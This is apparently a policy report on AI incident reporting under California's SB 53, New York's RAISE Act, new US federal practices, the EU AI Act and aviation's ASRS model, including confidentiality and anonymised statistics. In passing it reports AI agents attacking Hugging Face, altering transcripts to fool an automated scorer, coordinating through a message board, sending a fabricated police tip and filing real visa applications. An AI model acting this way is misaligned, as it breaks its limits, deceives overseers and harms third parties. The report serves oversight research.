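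Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone suffering harm. The law does not otherwise cover near misses.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company does not miss them by being slow to notice an incident. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and nobody detected it for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

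The four-item form that Cal OES must provide includes the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it. Without the discovery date, neither Cal OES nor a researcher could tell from the form whether a company had met the 15-day deadline, or calculate how long AI failures go unnoticed. A company may volunteer the date, and Cal OES could presumably add a question about it, since the statute lists what the form must include and does not prohibit other questions.

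### Who may read the reports

Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Researchers are not on the list of recipients, and they cannot get the reports through the California Public Records Act because SB 53 exempts the reports from it.

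The statute therefore gives researchers no route to the records. It also doesn't expressly ban Cal OES from sharing incident reports with a researcher under contract, and an exemption from public requests doesn't quite amount to a duty of secrecy. But Cal OES has a list of permitted recipients and would probably want clearer authority before adding a university to it. Large developers must assess the risks of their own internal use of models and send Cal OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The rule is stricter for reports related to internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

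Under SB 53, a developer may redact documents it publishes itself, such as its safety framework, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the original for five years. The required description resembles the redaction statement that METR negotiated with OpenAI. Cal OES does not have to describe or explain what it leaves out of the annual summary, so readers may not learn that anything is missing.

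Employees also provide information about incidents. LawAI explains that the law protects any employee who tells the authorities that a company failed to report an incident, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. The Attorney General must publish a separate annual summary of reports from "covered employees", whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a researcher compared the two summaries and found many employee reports but few company reports, that would suggest companies were under-reporting, although employees may also report other dangers. Re-identification is more serious in the employee summary, since a count of one could expose that employee to retaliation at work.

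### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

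Most of the definition supports that answer. The attack caused no known death or injury, so it doesn't qualify under the parts covering theft of weights and loss of control. An unsupervised cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk under the definition, but no public information suggests damage close to $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Some agents had altered their transcripts to mislead an automated scorer, which could be considered either part of OpenAI's monitoring or just a tool for marking the test. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation. Whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, because the statute doesn't define how to measure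 it. Snow also testified five days before the outside researchers began the visit on which they discovered the altered records, so his answer could not have taken their discovery into account, though it may still be correct.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Under a confidential scheme, outsiders cannot tell whether a year had no incidents or companies failed to report them, and a zero in the first annual summary would not resolve this.

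### Twelve incidents from five companies

SB 53 requires the annual summary to be anonymised and aggregated. It covers incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works best with many contributors, and California has very few. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers that met the law's training threshold, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since, but few companies can afford training on this scale.

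Suppose five companies, A to E, file 12 reports in a year. The fictitious table below is the state's copy, which gives the letter of the company that filed each report. The public version would omit the letters.

| Incident | Internal use | Customer use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceived its developer | 4 (A, A, B, C) | 3 (A, B, D) | 7 |
| Loss of control that injured someone | 1 (E) | 4 (A, B, C, D) | 5 |
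| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Anyone with a little outside knowledge could identify company E from the single report in the second row. Suppose a newspaper had reported in March that E abruptly switched off an agent in its own laboratory, and that no other company was known to have had such trouble. Readers could then infer from the published "1" that E had admitted losing control of the agent and that someone was hurt, two facts the newspaper may not have known.

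Statistical agencies often deal with this through a minimum-contributor rule, publishing a number only if enough organisations contributed to it. Cal OES might set the minimum at three, because with two contributors, each could subtract its own reports and learn how many the other had filed. A minimum number of incidents would be weaker protection, because four reports from a single company could meet it.

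With a minimum count of three per cell, Cal OES would blank out E's cell and publish the rest. Readers could still work out that the missing number is 1, because the row total is 5 and the other cell in the row is 4. The column total gives the same answer.

To prevent this subtraction, Cal OES has to hide a second cell in the same row and another in the same column. Readers could still use the one remaining cell, the 3 in the top row, to work out the hidden ones, so Cal OES has to hide that too and publish only the totals. E's cell could now hold any number from 0 to 5, so E is reasonably safe. But readers can no longer see whether models escape control more often inside companies or in use by customers, which the table was meant to show.

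Later releases can also undo the protection. SB 53 lets companies amend their reports. If Cal OES corrected last year's totals after a single amendment, the difference between the two versions would reveal what that company had changed. Pooling three years of reports would help protect the companies in a small state table, but only if Cal OES had not already published the first two years separately.

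### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result will be almost equally likely whether or not one contributor's data are included. Let D and D′ be two sets of reports that differ only in that contributor, and let M be the random procedure that produces the published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

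Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, exp(ε) is about 1.65, so a rival who thought there was a 50% chance that E had filed its report could raise that estimate to at most 62% after reading the figures, however much else the rival knew.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The noise has scale b = Δ/ε and standard deviation √2 × b, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most one contributor could change the count.

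If the aim is to hide the presence of one report, Δ is 1. The scale is then 1/0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation about 2.8. But a company might care more about hiding whether it filed anything. A company with up to four reports could change the counts by 4, which raises the scale to 8 and the standard deviation to about 11.3. The noise matters far less for a large count than for a small one:

| What the noise protects | Standard deviation | Published figure for a true count of 3 | Published figure for a true count of 300 |
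|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 2.8 | −3 to 9 | 294 to 306 |
| One company with up to four reports | 11.3 | −21 to 27 | 276 to 324 |

The ranges contain the published figure 95% of the time. An error of 6 in a count of 300 hardly matters, and even an error of 24 would leave a usable national statistic. But when the true count is 3, the weaker protection gives a negative number about one time in nine. With the stronger protection, readers could not tell 3 from 0 or from 20. Rounding negative results up to zero makes the table look more sensible but does not recover the lost information.

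More reports would not solve this if they came from only a few companies. A count of 300 requires at least 75 companies if each files at most four reports. If five companies filed 60 reports each, hiding one company's contribution would require noise with a standard deviation of about 170. Differential privacy can therefore protect individual reports in a scheme that receives many, but it cannot hide one of five companies without making the count too noisy to be useful.

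The guarantee also no longer holds if officials release the exact numbers elsewhere. Cal OES would have to calculate its totals from the noisy cells, and its staff could not testify that the agency had received exactly 12 reports. A company's protection weakens with every annual release that includes its reports, because the ε values of the releases add up.

Because there are so few companies, Cal OES could ask each one for permission to include its incidents. OpenAI has already described several incidents under its own name, and a company that has done so loses little if the state includes them. For other incidents, the summary could describe common causes and remedies without giving counts, although a distinctive cause can also identify a company. Researchers would probably learn more from reading the full reports in a secure research environment than from any version of the table. They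 could then publish checked conclusions about why safeguards failed instead of counts of failures. The legislature would almost certainly have to authorize this explicitly.

### New York's deadline and its new office

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on the day California's first summary is due. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours.

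Accounts of the December version differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies must report an incident even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the deadline as running from the company's determination that an incident occurred. Reports based on reasonable belief will arrive earlier and include more false alarms. A deadline that runs from a determination gives a company some room to keep investigating before the 72 hours start.

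New York's form is no more detailed than California's. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York, including the question about internal use. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services rather than to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Attorney General still enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private individuals cannot sue under the law.

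New York's new office will also assess large developers and issue annual public reports, Government Technology wrote after the December signing. The office can make rules, which might be the easiest way to set terms for outside researchers. Cal OES's rulemaking power under SB 53's reporting section is narrower and concerns which federal reporting standards it will accept in place of the state's own.

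Both laws cover mostly the same companies, so many incidents will probably appear in both states' records. If California withholds a number that New York publishes, readers could fill the gap from New York's report. The two offices would need to agree on categories and on which table cells to withhold. They would also need to coordinate any random noise they add, because a reader could average two separately randomised versions of the same count to estimate it more accurately.

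Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors reasons to avoid filing the incident reports it depends on. They want the state to make reporting less burdensome and to set strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They also warn that incident figures will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows an incident. Developers often cannot observe what happens to models whose weights anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to other companies in the supply chain.

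### The federal channel

The federal government began building its own reporting channel in October 2026. On the 16th, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires agencies to use that term in official communications.

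NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits on the task or the measures for human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold but clearly meets the definition of a control incident.

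NIST had been working with different categories five months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm resulting from an AI system's use or malfunction. Neither would have covered an agent that left its test environment without an attacker's help and without harming anyone. The October definition includes such events, which can reveal a weak safeguard early.

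The word "uninstructed" also narrows the definition by excluding actions directed by the operator or by any adversarial source. An attack through EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft's assistant, would count as a cybersecurity incident instead. The distinction is useful for research into causes, but it can be hard to apply. During the Hugging Face attack, agents followed requests that other agents had posted on a message board. It is unclear from the definition whether the agents that posted the requests were an adversarial source, though calling them one would seem to stretch the term. A four-line report would not contain enough information to decide.

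National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes reporting practices under which companies first meet any legal duties to report, including to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it compromised. Companies should also notify organisations whose systems the agent exploited and share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' security staff, who may therefore receive better data than independent researchers.

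Some information does reach the public, but it comes from the companies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The agencies do not commit in either account to publishing what they receive, even as totals, or to letting researchers see it. A researcher could file a request under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts confidential business information and classified records.

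The White House is developing a second reporting channel. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that its new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials. The process has a broader scope than the three agencies' document and includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person gets around a model's safeguards.

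Federal reporting could eventually leave California with less data. Cal OES may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to comply with the federal standard, which need not require a report to California. Incidents reported only to the federal government would presumably be missing from the state's annual summary. The October practices seem unlikely to qualify, since sharing with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, but a mandatory process designed by the Force might.

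The terms of federal sharing are still undecided. In November, NIST published the findings of its May workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will also consider how existing guidance could cover technical evidence and the context of an incident. If NIST settles on common fields for incident records now, researchers might eventually be able to combine records from several companies more easily than they can merge the public incident databases.

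### Why candid reports create legal exposure

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts to help establish what the company knew and when.

If the customer whose backups the agent deleted sued for negligence, they would generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The sample report would support much of that argument, because it states that the operator had given the agent write access that its task did not need. A near-miss report could weaken the company's defense further. If the company had reported in March that the same agent almost deleted a folder, it could hardly argue in June that nobody could have foreseen the loss. A company that never wrote the March report would be in a better position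 in court, although it would have learned less.

Incident reports submitted to Cal OES are only partly protected from disclosure. The exemption from the Public Records Act prevents journalists from obtaining a report through a records request, but it does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. The state may also share a report with other agencies, including ones with enforcement powers. A company that omits unfavorable details may violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

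The federal practices increase the evidence a company will have, because they call for companies to preserve model weights, logs and the agents' reasoning to the extent an investigation requires, and to write a report after they recover. National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape litigation discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, and expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. The federal document does not address legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, so National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate.

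That advice is sensible for companies but unhelpful for research. Privilege generally protects communications made to obtain legal advice, not the underlying facts, so a court could still obtain the logs. But the analysis researchers would most like to read, of why the safeguard failed, may be in a memo to the company's lawyers. Showing that memo to a researcher could forfeit the privilege, even if the researcher promised to keep it confidential. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. To help researchers too, a safe harbour would have to cover what a company shares with them as well as what it files with the state.

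## Incident reports and the scientific panel under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act protects incident reports by requiring everyone who handles them to keep them confidential. It contains no safe harbour for companies that share the reports with researchers. However, the 60 outside scientists on the Act's scientific panel can seek information that a university could not obtain, provided they also keep it confidential.

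### Two duties to report

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable kind. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so Company A's fictitious run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

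The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed several of the AI Act's dates and recipients in July 2026. The table follows the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table also includes the deadlines in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the Commission published in July 2025.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
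|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harms |
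| Recipient | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, or in some cases the AI Office | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 |

The code's deadlines are not legally binding. Companies can follow the code to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55, but those that decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so the week or more that OpenAI took to realise its own agents were attacking Hugging Face would not have counted towards them.

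Article 73 may produce few reports for some time. The rules that the Omnibus postponed include the section that determines which systems are high-risk, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives their new start date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. Until these rules apply, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

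The records will also be scattered. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because other laws already cover injuries and deaths. A researcher with every Article 73 report would therefore still miss patients harmed by a faulty diagnostic system.

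After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. This rule can only protect evidence that was recorded and kept. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months but does not specify that the logs must record an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents. An attacker could also corrupt an agent's memory over more than six months, by which time the earliest logs may have been deleted. In the example of the deleted backups, the log might record the deletion but omit the misread folder name that caused it.

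The Commission was meant to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). If reports used the same fields, researchers could compare them across countries.

### OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face attack

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, which California did not require it to report. It is unclear whether the AI Act required the notice. OpenAI has signed the code, and a cyberattack by a company's own agents appears to fit the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model, though some were copies of one OpenAI was already selling.

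The notice made little visible difference to what the public knew. GovAI traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. It does not list notices to regulators as a source. Outsiders learned about the agents' message board and altered records from METR's investigation, which OpenAI was free to refuse.

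EU rules did not require that investigation, or any other by independent outsiders. They also do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, specify which data companies must preserve, and extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The last change would remove the doubt about unreleased models.

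### What Article 78 keeps secret

Article 78 applies to the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, in particular to protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
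- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

These interests correspond to three of the dangers of sharing: leaks, evasion by violators and disruption of enforcement. The list does not mention the fear that companies will report less. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality as ensuring "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting infrastructure itself. An attacker who obtained detailed incident reports would learn which weaknesses had been exploited before.

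Many officials can nevertheless read the reports. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If an incident may have breached fundamental rights, they must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, and these bodies can request documents they need for their work. The Commission and EU countries may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement, so a Canadian regulator could receive an incident report that a researcher in Brussels could not.

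Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need for the original purpose. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it could destroy the records a researcher would need to test whether a safeguard reduced failures over five years. An authority could avoid this loss by keeping a de-identified version, if the law allows it to treat research as part of the original purpose.

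The article does not prohibit published totals, but Articles 55 and 73 do not require them. California, by contrast, must produce an annual summary. Some incidents may become public through enforcement. When the AI Office finds that a company under its direct supervision has broken the rules for AI systems, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. These decisions are a poor sample of incidents, however, because a company that reports promptly and fixes the fault may never appear in them.

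### A university asks for the reports

Suppose that in November 2026 a research group at a Belgian university asks the AI Office for all incident reports from the past 12 months. The group wants to know whether agents fail more often because they misread instructions or because operators give them too much access.

An informal letter asking for incident reports would probably get a refusal. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers get data from large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for incident reports. The group could try national authorities, but Article 73 has applied only since 2 August, so their reports would cover less than four months. Each country's freedom-of-information law would apply to its own authority, so a full set could require 27 separate requests. It would be simpler to ask the Commission for the notifications it has received from those countries,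 even if they contain less than the original reports.

The group's next step would be a formal request under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Any EU citizen or resident can make one without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in complex cases. It would consult the companies if it was unclear whether their reports could be released, and an EU country could ask the Commission not to release that country's documents without its agreement.

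The law allows the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. An incident report could qualify on both grounds, because it may reveal how a model works and the AI Office may still be deciding whether the company broke the law. Neither exception applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the EU courts generally expect more than a broad appeal to transparency or science. The exception for public security has no such override, so the Commission could use it to withhold a report that describes a working attack.

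In some fields, such as competition investigations, the courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from its file would cause harm, without examining each one. The Commission could argue for the same presumption here, though its case would be weaker for reports that never led to an investigation.

The Commission would most likely invoke the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. It must release any part of a document that the exceptions don't cover, so the group might receive heavily redacted documents. The redacted report on the deleted backups might give the month, the phrase "serious harm to property" and a statement that the company had taken corrective action. It would omit the transcript, the list of permissions and the cause, which the group needs to answer its question. Even the month could help identify the company, because the Commission must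 publish a list of models with systemic risk.

If the Commission refused, the group could ask it to reconsider and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court, though a court case could easily last longer than the research grant.

The document-access law is also poorly suited to this purpose because it makes documents available to everyone. The Commission cannot use it to show the full reports only to the Belgian group, in a secure research environment and under a promise of confidentiality. Releasing the transcript of a successful attack to the group would also make it available to future attackers. The Commission therefore has to judge the request as if it were publishing the reports, even though the group would accept much stricter terms.

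### Sixty scientists inside the boundary

The scientific panel gives outside experts access on stricter terms. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI. The European Commission chose the 60 members through an open call. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. Their fields include advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society.

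artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the selection rules. Each country in the EU and in the associated European trade areas gets at least one expert and at most three, and at least 80% of the members must come from those countries. With 60 seats, that leaves up to 12 for experts from elsewhere. The panel includes several working academics. The University of Cambridge reports that three current members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence have joined, along with two former members.

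Panel members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The rules, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, say that during their term they may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". They must also publish a declaration of interests. Applied strictly, the ban on contracts could exclude people who have personally signed agreements to study a company's internal records, who have some of the most relevant experience. It is less clear whether the ban covers a professor whose university accepts money from an AI company. The public declarations could help outsiders spot such ties if members have to list their employers' funding.

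### How the panel can obtain information

Suppose a panel member reads about agents posting on a public wiki and suspects that a widely sold model is coordinating with copies of itself without permission. The Act and its implementing rules allow the following steps:

1. A rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a topic, drafts a request for the company's records. At least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, must authorise it, and it must explain why the information is necessary and proportionate.
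2. The AI Office grants or refuses the request. If it agrees, the Commission may write to the company, which must supply the information and can face a fine if what it supplies is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
3. If the panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. This takes a simple majority.
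4. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the EU countries. It may then demand more documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to restrict it, but the Act does not oblige it to do any of these things.

The panel can issue an alert without the AI Office's permission, using information its members have gathered themselves. It can also warn that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk before the Commission has classified it that way. But the AI Office can refuse the panel's request for evidence, so the members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the company's records.

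The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can do this when a company's documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can request source code and access to the model through a software interface or other technical means. METR's researchers could not run the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could legally require such access for its experts, at least for a model on the EU market. The exemption for research and testing might still prevent this for an unreleased model.

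The Act's list of tasks for the panel includes classifying models, developing evaluation methods and warning of systemic risks, but it does not mention incident reports. The AI Office could presumably show such reports to the panel when asking for advice. The Act explicitly tasks the AI Board, whose members represent governments, with advising on the serious incident reports under Article 73.

### Expertise without freedom to publish

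Panel members must keep confidential any information they obtain through their work. The panel itself publishes its opinions, recommendations and records of stakeholder hearings, while protecting confidential business information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Members can presumably continue to publish research based on other sources, but a member who found a pattern in confidential transcripts could not freely publish a paper about it. Article 68, which establishes the panel, provides no procedure for clearing such a paper. It also has no equivalent of the redaction statement in which METR told readers when OpenAI had removed something important.

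It is too early to judge the panel by its results. Its members took up their posts in June 2026, and the Commission's powers to demand information from model developers and evaluate their models began to apply only on 2 August.

The scientific panel gives the AI Office specialists it might struggle to hire, and they can examine material that a company would never give to a university. A company can't end their access by declining to invite them back, as OpenAI could have done with METR. Members may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, so the AI Office cannot legally tell them what to conclude. The Commission would find it difficult to ignore an alert from a majority of the panel's 60 experts if the public knew about it.

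The panel's main weakness is that the AI Office has so much influence over what it studies. The Office asks for most of the advice, decides whether to pass on requests for information and manages conflicts of interest. This leaves the panel badly placed to find the Office's own mistakes, though it may be good at finding a company's. If the Office consistently misclassified incident reports, panel members might notice only if it showed them the reports. They also could not publish the evidence without the Office's cooperation, so they are expert advisers rather than independent researchers.

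The AI Office could reduce this weakness without a new law. It could give the panel each year's incident reports, let the members choose what to analyse, and publish their findings, stating anything important it had removed. Article 68 appears to allow this, since it lets the panel support enforcement and develop methods. The Belgian group would then at least get an answer from scientists who had read the full reports.

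## Aviation safety reports and the AI incident bodies modelled on them

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets anyone read first-hand accounts of what went wrong, which the Belgian group could not get. Pilots and other aviation workers file reports with NASA, which cannot punish them, and NASA publishes a selection without names. Several proposals for AI incident reporting copy parts of this design. ASRS is very good at finding hazards but poor at measuring how common they are. Its method of protecting reporters also works only because so many people file reports.

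### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's safety newsletter. In December TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The agency recognised that pilots would hesitate to trust a body with enforcement powers, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA therefore took over as a neutral third party in April 1976, with FAA funding.

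Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 300 feet too high. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to December 2023, sets out what happens to her report:

1. She files it online or on paper, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send a de-identified alert to an organisation able to fix it.
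3. The analysts group all reports on the same event and choose which events to study in full. They may telephone the pilot with questions.
4. They return the top strip of the form, which carries her name and the date stamp, as her proof of filing. They then remove other identifying details and destroy the original.
5. Her account enters a public database, along with the analysts' codes for the type of event and its causes.

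Fewer than one report in five gets as far as the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data.

Filing also gives the pilot a limited safe harbour. If a controller noticed the climb, the FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. To qualify, she has to prove that she sent the report within ten days, and the mistake must have been inadvertent. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and mistakes that show a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA does not use the reports in enforcement and may not ask NASA who wrote them. However, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. An injured passenger could still sue.

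NASA received 106,087 aviation safety reports in 2023. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing for the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 a year and put the processing cost at roughly $3 million, or $24 a report. About 85% of the reports come through airlines, which collect them in their own safety programmes and forward selected fields to NASA. Most reports therefore reach the employer before they reach a neutral agency.

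### What people have learned from the reports

Much of the benefit comes from reports of hazards that someone can fix quickly. NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway. Another alert identified two charts showing different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon, and the FAA arranged a correction. In cases like these, one credible report is enough, even if many other pilots noticed the same fault and didn't report it.

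NASA had also published 64 studies and special papers, on subjects from de-icing to memory lapses and crews' failures to monitor their instruments. Since 2007 it has worked with the FAA on encounters with wake vortices, the turbulent air behind an aircraft, and recorded factors such as aircraft spacing and runway layout. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a NASA-funded project, used large language models to search the reports for ways in which people coped with problems. Nobody could have planned for that method in 1976, but it was possible because NASA had kept the narratives as well as the codes.

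NASA sets its research agenda together with government and industry organisations, so much of the resulting research is not strictly independent. But outsiders can do their own research without permission, using a public database that handles more than 2,100 queries a month. NASA staff also run custom searches on request, though universities, research organisations and students made only four of about 230 such requests between 2014 and 2023.

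NASA does not verify ASRS records, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so they contain what people believe they saw. De-identification has also removed useful facts. Until 1995 the database omitted the make and model of the aircraft, according to the FAA, which makes the older records almost useless for comparing aircraft types. Nobody can restore the missing details, because NASA destroyed the original reports.

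### Why the reports do not give failure rates

The number of voluntary reports is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people choose to report. A researcher sees only the result. In this fictitious example, two airlines fly the same number of flights and make the same number of altitude errors in the first year:

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline North, year 1 | 200 | 60% | 120 |
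| Airline South, year 1 | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Airline South, year 2 | 150 | 40% | 60 |

Judged by report count, North looks four times as dangerous as South in the first year, but the only difference is that its crews are more candid. South then hires a safety manager who persuades crews to report more and helps them make fewer errors. Its reports double while its errors fall by a quarter. A newspaper that ranked airlines by report count would mark North down for its crews' candor and would mark South down even though it had become safer.

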